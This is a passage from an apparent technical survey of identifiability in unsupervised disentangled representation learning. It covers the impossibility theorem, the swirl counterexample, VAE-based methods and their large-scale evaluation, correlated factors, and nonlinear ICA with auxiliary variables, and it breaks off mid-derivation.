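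The construction always yields independent axes, and it makes no reference to the factors. Suppose s and c are independent and uniform between 0 and 1, and the observations are x_1 = s + c and x_2 = c. When s + c is at most 1, the construction gives

y_1 = (s + c)²/2,  y_2 = c/(s + c).

A disc with size s = 0.3 and hue c = 0.2 has the code (0.125, 0.40). If the disc grows to s = 0.6 and keeps its hue, the code becomes (0.32, 0.25), so both coordinates change even though only the size did.

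If the construction starts with x_2 instead, on the same data, the first axis is c. Given c, x_1 is uniform between c and c + 1, so the second axis is exactly s. This code is the pair of true factors in reverse order. The code that starts with x_1 does not recover them, but both codes consist of two independent uniform variables, so testing for independence cannot distinguish them.

These observations are a linear mixture of two uniform sources, which linear ICA can separate. Whether independence identifies the sources depends on which maps the learner considers. No linear map of x produces the bad code, so a linear learner can't arrive at it. If the learner allows every invertible map, it can produce either the sources or the bad code, and independence doesn't distinguish between them.

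Hyvärinen and Pajunen showed that the solutions are far from unique, because families of maps turn one set of independent factors into another with the same distribution. *On Pitfalls of Identifiability in Unsupervised Learning* (Ghosh, Gresele and colleagues, 2022) reproduces one of these families. Its maps act on two independent factors that are uniform between −1 and 1, so that together they fill a square. Each map is defined by a radius R between 0 and 1 and a non-zero number a. It leaves every point further than R from the centre where it is, and rotates each point at a smaller distance r about the centre by the angle a(r − R), in radians.

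The swirl rotates each circle inside the radius R by an angle that depends on the circle's radius. This preserves area, so the points still fill the square evenly. The angle shrinks to zero at r = R, so there is no tear at the edge of the swirl. Each value of a gives a different alternative set of factors.

Ghosh and colleagues plot an example with a = 3.6 and R = 0.9. With these values, the factors (0.5, 0) become about (0.07, −0.50), and (0.5, 0.3) become about (0.48, −0.33). Changing only the second factor therefore changes the first coordinate by about 0.41.

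### The impossibility theorem for disentanglement

Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2019), in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, proved a version of this result that applies directly to disentanglement. Their Theorem 1 covers two or more factors with a factorised prior, which means that the joint density is a product, p(z) = p(z_1) ⋯ p(z_d). For any such prior, there are infinitely many invertible maps T from the space of factors onto itself with two properties:

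- T(z) has the same distribution as z.
- ∂T_i/∂z_j is non-zero for every i and j, at almost every z.

The second property means that every coordinate of T(z) depends on every factor, which completely violates the non-mixing requirement. The proof builds T in four steps.

1. Apply to each factor its own cumulative distribution function. The results are independent and uniform between 0 and 1.
2. Apply the inverse of the Gaussian distribution function, Φ⁻¹, to each result. This gives independent Gaussians with mean 0 and variance 1.
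3. Multiply the vector of Gaussians by an orthogonal matrix A that has no zero entries. The covariance becomes AAᵀ = I, so the results are again independent Gaussians with variance 1.
4. Undo step 2 and then step 1 on each coordinate. This restores the original distributions.

Steps 1, 2 and 4 act on each coordinate separately and preserve the order of its values, so only step 3 mixes coordinates. By the chain rule, ∂T_i/∂z_j is therefore the matrix entry A_ij times a positive number, and this derivative cannot be zero.

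Infinitely many suitable matrices exist. Locatello and colleagues use reflections of the form A = I − 2vvᵀ, where v is a vector of length 1. Its first entry is √α, for any α between 0 and ½, and its remaining entries are equal. With three factors and α = 1/3, the diagonal entries of A are 1/3 and all others are −2/3. Each new axis then weights each of the other two factors twice as heavily as its own, with the opposite sign.

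To illustrate the effect on two uniform factors, suppose step 3 rotates a pair of Gaussians (a, b) by 45 degrees, giving ((a − b)/√2, (a + b)/√2). The table shows how the values for three discs change through the proof, with size listed first and hue second.

| True factors | As Gaussians | After the rotation | New factors |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.9, 0.5) | (1.28, 0) | (0.91, 0.91) | (0.82, 0.82) |
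| (0.1, 0.5) | (−1.28, 0) | (−0.91, −0.91) | (0.18, 0.18) |
| (0.9, 0.9) | (1.28, 1.28) | (0, 1.81) | (0.50, 0.97) |

The first two discs differ only in size, and the first and third differ only in hue, but both new factors differ in each pair. Over the whole dataset, the new factors are still independent and uniform, just as the true ones are.

Because T is invertible, the rival factors T(z) and mixing function f ∘ T⁻¹ produce the same images as z and f. Suppose a method, given only these images, learns a code that separates the true size and hue. If the rival factors were the real ones, the method would learn the same code from the same images, and that code would mix the real factors completely. So any code the method learns fails to separate the real factors in at least one of the two cases.

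The rival code keeps all the information about the factors because T is invertible, so a sufficiently flexible predictor could compute the size of a disc from (0.82, 0.82). But T is curved when the factors are uniform, so a linear predictor could not recover the size exactly. The theorem therefore rules out even linear identifiability, the weaker guarantee that allows the turned code.

### What the theorem assumes and leaves open

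The argument works only if the learner must accept f ∘ T⁻¹ as a possible mixing function whenever it accepts f. This holds if every invertible function is admissible. If only linear functions are admissible and the factors are uniform, T is nonlinear, so f ∘ T⁻¹ is ruled out, in agreement with Comon's theorem. If the factors are instead Gaussian with variance 1, steps 1 and 2 cancel, as do the two halves of step 4, so T is just the rotation. Then f ∘ T⁻¹ is also linear, which is why linear ICA cannot identify Gaussian sources. A later section covers restrictions on f between allowing only linear functions and allowing every invertible one.

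Locatello and colleagues prove the theorem only for factorised priors, though they expect it to extend to others. One can build such rivals directly for dependent factors by replacing step 1 with Darmois's construction, which turns variables with any joint density into independent uniform ones, and reversing the construction at the end. Knowing exactly how size and hue depend on each other therefore doesn't rule out every rival, because some match this dependence. Ghosh and colleagues cite a broader statement from earlier work, that "models with any form of unconditional prior" are unidentifiable in this setting. A prior is unconditional if it doesn't change with a label, a time stamp or some other recorded quantity.

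The theorem also requires a density, so it doesn't cover factors with only a few possible values, but these can have rivals too. If discs come in ten sizes and ten hues, and all hundred combinations are equally common, any reshuffling of the combinations leaves their frequencies unchanged. If the frequencies differ, only combinations with the same frequency can be swapped, which can rule out many of these rivals.

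The learner in the theorem is given only the distribution of single observations, with no labels, no record of which image followed which, and no pairs of images that share a factor. The theorem doesn't apply to a learner with any of these.

The theorem also does not predict which solution a particular method will find. Under the theorem, f and f ∘ T⁻¹ are equally acceptable, but a real network may fit one of them much more easily than the other. If the true mixing function is simpler than its rivals, a method biased toward simple functions may well find the right factors. Locatello and colleagues say that the method needs an inductive bias toward certain solutions, and that those solutions must be the true ones for the data. The theorem cannot establish whether existing methods and image datasets meet these conditions, so they trained more than 12,000 models to find out.

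### A claimed escape through independent support

*Desiderata for Representation Learning* (Wang and Jordan, 2022) proposes a way to identify factors from unlabelled data alone, replacing independence with a condition on which combinations of values can occur. The condition, called independent support, is that the possible values of each factor don't depend on the values of the others. If the factors have bounded ranges, the possible combinations fill a box. The factors can still be correlated. For example, large discs may usually be red, as long as every hue sometimes occurs at every size.

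The condition comes from Wang and Jordan's causal view of the factors. They call a code disentangled if its coordinates represent features that generate the data and have no causal effect on one another, though the features may share common causes. They prove that such features have independent support if no common cause makes any value of a feature impossible. In their example, "the animal is a rabbit" and "the background is the sea" fail the condition because a rabbit in the picture rules out the sea behind it.

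Testing for independent support is a good way to detect rotations. If size and hue fill a square, the 45-degree code fills a diamond, and the corners of the box around the diamond are empty. Wang and Jordan measure such gaps with an independence-of-support score. After each axis is rescaled to run from 0 to 1, the score is the largest distance from any point in the box to the nearest combination that occurs. The true factors score 0, and the 45-degree code scores about 0.35, the distance from a corner of the box to the nearest edge of the diamond.

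The first version of the paper, from September 2021, contained a much stronger claim as Theorem 11. Under this theorem, any two continuous codes with independent support would differ only in the order of their axes and an invertible change to each axis, provided that both codes take values in a bounded region and carry the same information about the data. This would have amounted to disentanglement without labels or any restriction on f beyond continuity.

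Ghosh and colleagues refuted the claim with the swirl. The original factors and the swirled ones both fill the square from −1 to 1, so both have independent support. The swirl is continuous and has a continuous inverse, so both codes carry the same information. Every condition of the theorem holds, yet the swirl mixes the factors. The map from the proof of Theorem 1 by Locatello and colleagues would not have worked here, because it isn't continuous at the corners of the square. The swirl avoids this problem because it leaves the border unchanged. Ghosh and colleagues credit the example to the 1999 paper.

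The claim also fails for a more general reason. Independent factors always have independent support, so if independence is not enough to identify the factors, independent support cannot be enough under the same assumptions about f.

In February 2022 Wang and Jordan posted an amended theorem, with a footnote thanking Ghosh and colleagues for the counterexample. The amended theorem adds several conditions on the map from one candidate code to the other. The map must be differentiable, and the pattern of which outputs depend on which inputs must stay the same throughout the box. The swirl violates the second requirement because each output depends on both inputs inside the radius R but on only one outside it.

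Ghosh and colleagues were not satisfied with the repair. Its new conditions concern the relation between two candidate codes, whereas identifiability theorems normally place conditions on the process that generates the data, such as the mixing function. Ghosh and colleagues found it unclear what the new conditions imply about that process or whether anyone could test them. Testing them is a problem in practice because a learner has one code and no access to the true factors, so it cannot check how the two are related. Ghosh and colleagues also point out that excluding known counterexamples is necessary for identifiability but does not prove it.

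Another of the added conditions, as written, contradicts the theorem's conclusion when there are two or more factors. It requires each output of the map to be an invertible function of every input when the other inputs are held fixed. But the theorem concludes that each output depends on only one input, and an output that doesn't depend on an input cannot be an invertible function of it. Wang and Jordan may have meant the condition to cover only the inputs on which an output depends.

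The final version, published in the *Journal of Machine Learning Research* in 2024, no longer states Theorem 11 in the section that had contained it. Wang and Jordan now write that independent support alone is usually not enough to identify the factors, because one can often transform factors to give them independent support. For a formal guarantee, they refer to a 2023 paper by Kartik Ahuja and colleagues, which starts from factors already known up to a linear map. Independent support for every pair of axes then identifies the factors up to order, scale and offset. This works because a linear map that mixes the axes of a box does not produce another box with sides along the axes, whereas a curved map like the swirl can.

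However, the same section still describes the code with independent support as unique, up to a change to each axis, among all codes that carry the same information. The closing discussion repeats that the paper establishes that such codes are identifiable. The swirl is a counterexample to both statements unless linear identifiability has already been established.

The experiments do not support the broader claim either. Wang and Jordan compared the true factors with artificially mixed versions on four image datasets, and their score correctly distinguished the true factors in 89 to nearly 100 per cent of the pairs. But they mixed the factors using random cubic polynomials, which generally distort a box. A swirled code fills the box completely and would score 0, the same as the true factors.

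## Do unsupervised methods separate factors in practice?

The impossibility theorem does not rule out success in practice, because a network may fit the true mixing function more easily than the alternatives. From 2017 on, most attempts to exploit this changed the VAE's training objective to make the axes of the code independent.

### How the penalties work

Irina Higgins and colleagues introduced the β-VAE in 2017. It maximises

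E_q[log p(x | z)] − β KL(q(z | x) ‖ p(z)),

usually with β greater than 1. At β = 1 it is an ordinary VAE. Burgess, Higgins and colleagues (2018), in *Understanding disentangling in β-VAE*, treat each axis as a noisy channel. For every image, the encoder outputs a mean μ_j and a noise level σ_j for axis j, and the KL term for that axis is

½(μ_j² + σ_j² − log σ_j² − 1).

An axis with mean 0 and noise 1 for every image incurs no penalty and carries no information. Suppose instead that an axis encodes the disc's size with a noise level of 0.1, and that its means average 0 and have variance 0.99. Its average penalty is 2.3 nats (a nat is about 1.44 bits). With β = 4, this penalty becomes 9.2 in the objective, so the added precision is worthwhile only if it greatly improves the reconstruction.

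Burgess and colleagues trained two models on images of a blurred spot that varied only in its horizontal and vertical position. The model with β = 1 encoded position across four axes, while the model with β = 150 used two. But a high β makes reconstructions worse because less information gets through. To soften this trade-off, Burgess and colleagues replaced the KL penalty with γ|KL − C| and gradually raised the target C during training. Later papers call this method AnnealedVAE.

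One experiment measured which factors are worth transmitting first when a model's capacity is limited. It used dSprites, a set of images of white shapes that vary in position, size, shape and rotation. The model received the true factors as input, each with its own adjustable noise, and its total capacity rose from 0.5 to 25 nats. At low capacity the model transmitted only position. It added size at about 6 nats, and shape and rotation later. So the factors differ in how much they help reconstruction, but the experiment cannot show that a network would find them, because this model was given them.

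The other methods rest on a split of the KL term. Averaging the encoder's distribution q(z | x) over all images gives q(z), the distribution of sampled codes across the whole dataset. The average KL term then equals

I(x; z) + KL(q(z) ‖ p(z)),

the mutual information between image and code plus the distance of q(z) from the prior. The β-VAE penalises both, though dependence between axes shows up only in the distance from the prior. Kim and Mnih (2018), in *Disentangling by Factorising*, argued that penalising the information in the code may be neither necessary nor desirable. Their FactorVAE keeps the ordinary VAE objective and subtracts γ times the total correlation,

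TC = KL(q(z) ‖ q(z_1) ⋯ q(z_d)),

which is zero exactly when the axes are independent. Since nobody can compute this quantity directly for a large dataset, FactorVAE trains a second network to distinguish real codes from shuffled ones, in which each axis takes its value from a different image. Shuffling removes the dependence between axes, so the easier it is to tell the two kinds of code apart, the higher the total correlation.

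Chen, Li and colleagues independently arrived at the same penalty in *Isolating Sources of Disentanglement in VAEs* (2018). Their β-TCVAE splits the KL term further and applies β to the total correlation alone. It estimates the total correlation from batches of training data without a second network, which takes little compute but gives a biased estimate. Kumar, Sattigeri and Balakrishnan introduced DIP-VAE in *Variational Inference of Disentangled Latent Concepts from Unlabeled Observations* (2017). It penalises the distance between q(z) and the independent prior, though in practice it compares only their covariances. One version pushes the covariance matrix of the encoder's means towards the identity matrix, and the other does this for the sampled codes.

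Like any test of independence, these penalties cannot distinguish a code that matches the factors from a rotated version of it if the factors are independent Gaussians with equal variance. DIP-VAE's penalty compares only covariances, so it cannot distinguish the two codes even when the factors are not Gaussian. Kim and Mnih warned that low total correlation is necessary but not sufficient for disentanglement.

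### The 12,000-model study

Each of these papers reported better separation than its predecessors. In 2019, Locatello and colleagues tested the claims together. They implemented six methods (β-VAE, AnnealedVAE, FactorVAE, β-TCVAE and the two versions of DIP-VAE) and trained each on seven datasets, with six regularisation strengths (weights on the added penalty) and 50 random seeds per strength. A seed determines the random choices in training, such as the network's starting weights. This produced 12,600 models, all with the same architecture and ten axes. The team fixed the whole design in advance.

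The experiments used four datasets: dSprites, Cars3D, SmallNORB and Shapes3D. Shapes3D shows rendered objects that vary in size, colour and viewing angle, among other factors. The experiments also used three harder versions of dSprites, with random colours, noisy backgrounds, or patches of Edvard Munch's painting *The Scream* behind the shapes.

As the regularisation strength rose, the total correlation of the sampled codes generally fell, as the penalties' designers intended. But researchers normally use the encoder's mean as the code, without the noise, and the total correlation of the means generally rose. Only the DIP-VAE version that controls the means directly kept it consistently low. The two measures can differ because independent noise can hide dependence. Suppose two axes have identical means with variance 0.01, and the encoder adds independent noise with variance 0.99 to each.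 The correlation between the means is 1, but the correlation between the sampled values is only 0.01.

The disentanglement scores of the six methods overlapped heavily, and no method was consistently best. The choice of objective explained 37 per cent of the variance in scores on average. Objective and penalty strength together explained 59 per cent, and the remaining 41 per cent came from the seed. In many cases a good run with a poor setting beat a bad run with a good one. The exact shares depend on which strengths Locatello and colleagues tried, and they acknowledge that particular methods might have done better with others. The seed's share is the hardest for a user to deal with, because a user can reason about how strong a penalty should be but has no basis for preferring one seed to another.

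A user could train many models and keep the best if there were a way to recognise it without recorded factors. The team tried using the reconstruction error, the KL term, the training objective and the total correlation for this, but none of them reliably tracked the disentanglement scores.

Another option is to find a good setting on a dataset with recorded factors and reuse it elsewhere. To test this, the team picked the setting whose model, trained with one seed, scored highest on one dataset. They then compared a model with this setting and a new seed to a model chosen at random. *A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (Locatello, Bauer and colleagues, 2020) repeated the test in an extended study of more than 14,000 models, which added images of a real robotic arm and a seventh metric. The table shows how often the chosen setting did at least as well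 as the random model.

| Test conditions | 2019 study | 2020 extension |
|---|---|---|
| Same dataset, same metric | 80.7% | 81.9% |
| Same dataset, different metric | 62.6% | 62.1% |
| Different dataset, same metric | 59.3% | 59.6% |
| Different dataset, different metric | 54.9% | 52.7% |

Ties counted as successes, so even a random choice would have scored slightly above 50 per cent. The figures in the top row require recorded factors for the same images, and even then the chosen setting did worse than a random model almost one time in five. In the bottom row, the chosen setting had almost no advantage.

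*A Commentary on the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (Locatello, Bauer and colleagues, 2020), a short paper for practitioners, reports that the team found no way to distinguish good runs from bad ones without supervision. It describes a 2019 heuristic for doing this, based on the stability of the results, as worth exploring.

Locatello and colleagues also tested the common argument that disentangled codes let a system learn new tasks from fewer examples. The tasks were to predict each factor from the code. For every model, they divided a predictor's accuracy after training on 100 examples by its accuracy after training on 10,000. Models with higher disentanglement scores did not reliably have higher ratios. Shapes3D was a partial exception in the extended study, where boosted decision trees (predictors that combine many small trees) trained on 100 examples did better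 when the code was more disentangled.

This ratio is a crude measure. Some AnnealedVAE models had a high ratio on the *Scream* images only because they predicted poorly with any number of examples. Since few of the models separated the factors well, the result is also weak evidence of how useful a properly separated code would be, as Locatello and colleagues acknowledge. They mainly recommended that future work state which inductive biases and what supervision a method relies on, and they suggested settings with grouped observations, temporal structure or interaction.

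### Why VAEs often align with factors anyway

Some of the models did separate the factors well, even though the idealised VAE objective has the same value for every rotation of the code. Rolínek, Zietlow and Martius (2018), in *Variational Autoencoders Pursue PCA Directions (by Accident)*, trace this separation to a shortcut in the usual implementation, which makes the encoder's noise independent across axes to keep computation simple. The noise therefore has a diagonal covariance matrix. If the noise levels on two axes differ, rotating the code between those axes would require correlated noise, which a diagonal matrix cannot express. With this restriction, the objective no longer has the same value for every rotation.

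Suppose the decoder is roughly linear near a given code. A small amount of noise ε_j on axis j then shifts the reconstructed image by ε_j times column j of the decoder's Jacobian. Call this column c_j. Because the noise is independent across axes, the expected squared error it causes is

Σ_j ‖c_j‖² σ_j².

The KL term sets the price of precision, and Rolínek and colleagues hold it constant, which fixes the product of the noise variances σ_j². The best use of this budget is to put less noise on the axes that affect the image most, until every axis causes the same error. With d axes, the total error is then

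d · (∏_j ‖c_j‖² σ_j²)^(1/d).

Only the lengths of the columns can still change. Rotating the code changes these lengths but not the volume of the box that the columns span. The product of the lengths is at least this volume, and equals it only when the columns are perpendicular. So the error is lowest when the code's axes change the image in perpendicular directions.

Rolínek and colleagues illustrate this with a decoder that turns the code (a, b) into three outputs, (4a + b, −3a + b, 5a − b). The squared lengths of its columns are 50 and 3. If the product of the noise variances is 1, the lowest possible error is 2√(50 × 3), or 24.5. A 45-degree rotation changes the squared lengths to 30.5 and 22.5 and more than doubles the lowest possible error, to 52.4.

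Their main theorem covers nonlinear decoders, using the linear approximation at each data point. In every solution of their optimisation problem, the decoder's Jacobian has perpendicular columns at all the data points. The proof assumes that each latent axis either carries information with little noise or carries none and has no effect on the decoder. In their experiments, the approximation of the KL term based on this assumption stayed within 3 per cent of the true value for more than 90 per cent of training.

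To test the explanation, researchers removed the shortcut and trained a β-VAE whose noise could have any covariance. The table gives the results on dSprites. The disentanglement score is a version of the mutual information gap, and the table's last column shows how far the decoder's columns are from being perpendicular to each other.

| Model | Disentanglement score | Distance from perpendicular |
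|---|---|---|
| β-VAE | 0.33 | 0.76 |
| VAE | 0.21 | 1.08 |
| β-VAE with unrestricted covariance | 0.12 | 1.73 |
| Autoencoder without noise | 0.09 | 1.62 |
| Random decoder | – | 1.86 |

With unrestricted covariance, the β-VAE scored about as low as an ordinary autoencoder, which is good evidence that the diagonal matrix causes the alignment. Burgess and colleagues had suspected this but had no proof. The score of 0.33 is still modest and varied considerably between runs (standard deviation 0.15). Among repeated runs of the same β-VAE, those with more nearly perpendicular columns tended to score higher.

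The training method favours perpendicular columns whatever the true factors are, so it recovers the factors only if they also change the image in perpendicular directions. The disc images nearly meet this condition, because growth changes pixels at the rim while a change of hue mostly affects those inside. The three-output decoder does not quite meet it, because its columns, (4, −3, 5) and (1, 1, −1), are slightly off perpendicular. Turning the code by about 5 degrees makes them perpendicular and lowers the error from 24.5 to 23.2. If a and b were the true factors, the method would therefore favour a code that mixes them slightly.

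The mechanism also cannot separate factors whose effects are equally strong. Moving a round spot right or down changes the image by equal amounts in perpendicular directions, but so does moving it along either diagonal. Every rotation of the two axes therefore gives perpendicular columns, and the mechanism provides no reason to choose horizontal and vertical position over diagonal position. For this reason, Rolínek and colleagues require the effects to differ in strength. They compare the mechanism to principal component analysis (PCA), which chooses perpendicular axes by how much the data vary along them and does not test whether the axes are independent. A later section explains when perpendicular columns, as an assumption about the data themselves, are enough to identify the factors.

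### What happens when factors are correlated

All the datasets in the 12,000-model study contain independent factors by design. In *On Disentangled Representations Learned from Correlated Data*, Träuble, Creager and colleagues (2020) correlated one pair of factors at a time by choosing training images so that, for example, large objects in Shapes3D usually appeared at large viewing angles. They trained 4,260 models, including 2,880 with the same six unsupervised methods.

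They first proved that when factors are correlated, a code that separates them fits the data worse than one that mixes them. Suppose large discs are usually red and small ones blue. A VAE with one axis for size, one for hue and a fixed prior that treats the axes as independent would generate large blue discs far more often than they occur in the data. It therefore cannot match the distribution of the images, whereas a code that mixes the factors can. Under the impossibility theorem, by contrast, mixed and separated codes fit the data equally well. Their proof depends on the fixed, independent prior, which all six methods use.

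The trained models mixed the correlated factors, as expected. The team measured how hard it was to separate two factors using the axes that encode them, with higher scores meaning more entanglement. For object size and viewing angle in Shapes3D, the average score rose from 0.08 without correlation to 0.38 with the strongest correlation, while the median for the uncorrelated pairs stayed at about 0.09. The effect was much smaller on other data. The score rose from 0.11 to 0.17 for rotation and horizontal position in dSprites, and from 0.16 to 0.20 for two movements of the robotic arm. The mixing did not show up in the usual disentanglement scores, which average over all factors.

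In Shapes3D data where size and angle were strongly correlated, one axis typically followed the two as they increased together, and another followed the smaller departures from this pattern. This resembles the turned code. PCA would also find these axes, since correlated data vary most along the line of correlation.

The two factors were still recoverable from these models. Träuble and colleagues examined one model closely and found that it could reconstruct objects with combinations of size and angle absent from training. The codes for these new combinations extended the grid formed by the training codes, so a linear correction worked well. With 100 labelled images, a linear regression from the two mixed axes to the two factors lowered the entanglement score from 0.38 to 0.17, and 10,000 labels lowered it only to 0.15. Linear regression failed in some other cases, such as when a factor had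 no natural order. Training on pairs of images that differed in a single factor often produced perfect scores despite the correlation.

When a representation mixes correlated factors and one of them is a sensitive attribute, such as a person's sex, a decision based on the other factor may depend on the sensitive one. The team's measure of unfairness rose with the strength of the correlation.

Labels do not help if the objective still requires independence. *Disentanglement and Generalization Under Correlation Shifts* (2021) makes this point for codes divided into subspaces, one per attribute. If two attributes are correlated, subspaces that represent them accurately must share information, so minimising the mutual information between the subspaces makes the code less accurate, even with full supervision. The paper proposes minimising conditional mutual information instead, which allows the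 attributes to be correlated.

### Later methods

Some later methods replaced or supplemented the independence penalties with limits on the form of the code. *Disentanglement via Latent Quantization* (2023) restricts each axis to a small set of learned values. The encoder outputs a continuous number for each axis, the model rounds it to the nearest allowed value, and the decoder receives only the rounded numbers. The possible codes therefore form a regular grid. Rounding has no useful gradient, so the method computes gradients during training as if the rounding were absent.

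An example with ten sizes and ten hues shows why a grid may discourage mixing. A code that stores size on one axis and hue on the other needs ten values per axis and uses all 100 grid points. A code that stores their sum and difference needs 19 values per axis, so it uses only 100 of the grid's 361 points. If each axis is limited to ten values, this second code loses information and the reconstructions get worse.

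However, the grid alone does not identify the factors, because the reshuffled combinations from the previous section also fit it. A decoder could undo the reshuffling, but it would have to learn what each combination means separately. Without reshuffling, it can treat each value of an axis in much the same way whatever the values on the other axes. The method therefore still relies on the network learning simple decoders more easily than complicated ones.

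*Tripod* (2024) combines three inductive biases: quantisation, independence between the axes, and a penalty that limits how much one axis changes another's effect on the image. Its combined scores on four image benchmarks were 0.64 for DCI disentanglement, 0.57 for completeness and 0.93 for informativeness. On related measures based on mutual information, it scored 0.78 for modularity, 0.59 for compactness and 0.90 for explicitness. The paper claimed a new state of the art. Tripod also beat earlier methods that used one of the biases and versions of itself that used two, so the biases seem to complement each other.

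Both sets of scores show that the codes contained nearly all the information about the factors but were much worse at separating them.

Research on both approaches has continued. *Disentanglement with Factor Quantized Variational Autoencoders* (2024) adds a total-correlation penalty to a model whose axes each take one of a fixed number of values. *Disentangling Granularity* (2025) refines the penalty by repeatedly splitting total correlation into the dependence between groups of axes and the dependence within them, which can show where the dependence lies.

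## How does an observed label, time segment or environment make the factors recoverable?

The impossibility theorem assumes that the learner sees only single, unlabelled observations. In practice, datasets often also record an auxiliary variable u, such as the time of a measurement, the hospital that took a scan or the caption of a photograph. Observing u can make the factors recoverable even when the mixing function f is nonlinear, provided that the factors are independent of one another given u and that u changes their distributions in sufficiently different ways.

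Suppose two machines print the discs. One prints mostly large red discs and the other mostly small blue ones, but size and hue vary independently within each machine's output. The two factors are correlated over the whole dataset, but the first condition requires only that they be independent given the machine.

A rival set of factors must now fit every machine's output through a single mixing function. The swirl from the section on independence leaves a uniformly filled square unchanged, so the swirled factors fit the output of a machine that prints all sizes and hues equally often. If a second machine prints large discs more often than small ones, the swirled factors are dependent in its output, which rules them out.

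The general argument starts from the formula for a change of variables,

log p(x | u) = Σ_i log p(z_i | u) + log |det J(x)|,

where J is the Jacobian of the inverse of f. The last term depends on f but not on u, so it disappears when one subtracts the same expression for a reference value u_0:

log p(x | u) − log p(x | u_0) = Σ_i [log p(z_i | u) − log p(z_i | u_0)].

A learner can estimate the left side from data, because it is the log ratio of an image's density under u to its density under u_0. The right side is a sum of functions, each depending on one factor. Each additional value of u gives another equation of this form for the same z.

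### Time-contrastive learning

Hyvärinen and Morioka (2016), in *Unsupervised Feature Extraction by Time-Contrastive Learning and Nonlinear ICA*, turned this into a training method. Their method cuts a recording into segments, labels each data point with its segment number, and trains a neural network to predict that number from the data point. The network's last hidden layer, r(x), feeds a linear classifier. After training, the method discards the classifier and keeps r(x) as the code.

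With unlimited data and a flexible enough network, the classifier's score for segment τ, relative to the first segment, equals the log-ratio above up to a constant. The score has the form w_τ·r(x) + b_τ. In the simplest version of their model, each factor's density in segment τ is proportional to exp(λ_i(τ) q(z_i)), where q is one fixed function and only the weight λ_i(τ) changes. For a Gaussian with mean 0 and changing variance, q(z) = −z²/2. The log-ratio is then a weighted sum of q(z_1), …, q(z_n), so every segment gives a linear equation connecting these quantities to r(x). If the weights of the n factors change independently enough for the equations to have a unique solution, then

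q(z) = A r(x) + d

for some invertible matrix A and constant vector d.

Linear ICA can remove the matrix A because the quantities q(z_i) are independent and, since q has an upper limit, can't be Gaussian. This recovers something like the square of each factor, but not its sign. Hyvärinen and Morioka show that the sign is also recoverable in principle when q depends only on the absolute value of z_i and is strictly monotonic in it, though they add that this may be very difficult in practice. The observations with z_i = 0 form a surface that divides the rest into two halves, and one can call either half positive.

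In simulations with 20 factors and segments of 512 points, the method recovered q(z_i) reasonably well from nonlinear mixtures, while a linear method, a kernel method and a denoising autoencoder failed. Recovery improved with more segments and worsened as the mixing network got deeper.

Hyvärinen and Morioka also trained the network on magnetic recordings of brain activity from nine resting volunteers, without any labels. A linear classifier then used the network's ten features to tell whether the same people were hearing, seeing or feeling a stimulus, or receiving none. It was consistently more accurate than classifiers using features from the other methods. This is evidence that the features are useful, but not that they are separated. As the researchers note in a footnote, replacing the final linear ICA step with whitening would give the same accuracy, because the two differ only by a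 rotation.

The method requires the segments to be specified in advance. Hyvärinen, in his annotated list of *Publications*, describes a 2020 generalisation, developed with H. Hälvä, that estimates the segmentation during learning.

### Other auxiliary variables

*Nonlinear ICA Using Auxiliary Variables and Generalized Contrastive Learning* (Hyvärinen, Sasaki and Turner, 2018) allows u to be almost anything that affects the factors, such as the time, the previous observation, a class label, or the sound that accompanies an image. The method trains a network to distinguish real pairs (x, u) from pairs made by shuffling u across the dataset. The paper also drops the assumption that the densities have an exponential form.

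Their main theorem requires at least 2n + 1 suitable values of u for n factors. The number follows from the log-ratio. If rival factors ẑ fit the data equally well, the log-ratio is also a sum of functions of single coordinates of ẑ. Differentiating it with respect to two different coordinates, ẑ_a and ẑ_b, must therefore give zero. Written in terms of the true factors, this derivative contains two unknowns for each factor z_i:

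- the product (∂z_i/∂ẑ_a)(∂z_i/∂ẑ_b), and
- the second derivative ∂²z_i/∂ẑ_a∂ẑ_b.

So there are 2n unknowns, and their coefficients depend on u. Comparing 2n values of u with a reference value gives 2n equations. If the equations are linearly independent, every unknown is zero. The products are then zero for every pair of coordinates, so each true factor depends on only one coordinate of ẑ.

Hyvärinen and colleagues call this the assumption of variability and say it is their only assumption that isn't weak or natural. They prove that densities with only one changing statistic per factor, the main case in time-contrastive learning, can't meet it. For these densities they prove a separate theorem, which leaves a linear map undetermined. In their simulations, the new method performed about as well as time-contrastive learning. They applied linear ICA to the new method's output even in the case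 where the main theorem makes this unnecessary.

The theory needs the factors to be independent given the label u, and a label calculated from the observation itself can break that independence. Suppose we measure s and c from their averages and label each image by whether s + c is positive. Among the positive images, a disc with a low s must have a high c, so the factors are dependent given the label even if they were independent before. The same problem can arise when annotators choose a label by looking at several factors at once. A label fits the theory better when it records something that influenced the factors, such as the machine that printed the disc.

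### The identifiable VAE

Khemakhem, Kingma and colleagues (2020), in *Variational Autoencoders and Nonlinear ICA*, brought these results to the VAE. The identifiable VAE replaces the ordinary VAE's fixed prior with one that changes with u,

p(z | u) = ∏_i [Q_i(z_i) / Z_i(u)] exp(Σ_j T_ij(z_i) λ_ij(u)).

This is an exponential family. The functions T_ij, with j running from 1 to k, are the statistics of factor i, and u enters only through their weights λ_ij(u) and the normalising constant Z_i(u). A Gaussian whose mean and variance both change with u has two statistics, z and z². The observation is x = f(z) plus noise that doesn't depend on z or u.

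The first theorem says that the factors' statistics are identifiable up to a linear map under four conditions:

1. The mixing function f is injective, meaning that different factors never give the same noise-free observation. Unlike in time-contrastive learning, x may have more dimensions than z.
2. The characteristic function of the noise is non-zero almost everywhere, as it is for Gaussian noise.
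3. The statistics of each factor are differentiable almost everywhere and linearly independent of one another.
4. There are nk + 1 values of u, written u_0, …, u_nk, for which the matrix L with columns λ(u_1) − λ(u_0), …, λ(u_nk) − λ(u_0) is invertible.

Here λ(u) is the list of all nk weights, so L has nk rows and nk columns.

The proof compares the true model with a rival that gives the same distribution of observations for every u. Adding independent noise blurs a distribution, and the Fourier transform turns the blur into a multiplication, which one can undo by dividing. So the two models also agree without the noise. Taking logarithms and subtracting the equation for u_0 removes the Jacobian and the functions Q_i, which leaves

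Lᵀ T(z) = L̃ᵀ T̃(ẑ) + b,

where the tildes and ẑ belong to the rival. Multiplying by the inverse of Lᵀ gives T(z) = A T̃(ẑ) + c.

Whether the matrix A can still mix factors depends on the statistics. If each factor is a Gaussian with changing mean and variance, both z_i and z_i² must be sums of functions of single rival coordinates. The derivative of z_i² with respect to ẑ_a and then ẑ_b is

2 (∂z_i/∂ẑ_a)(∂z_i/∂ẑ_b) + 2 z_i ∂²z_i/∂ẑ_a∂ẑ_b.

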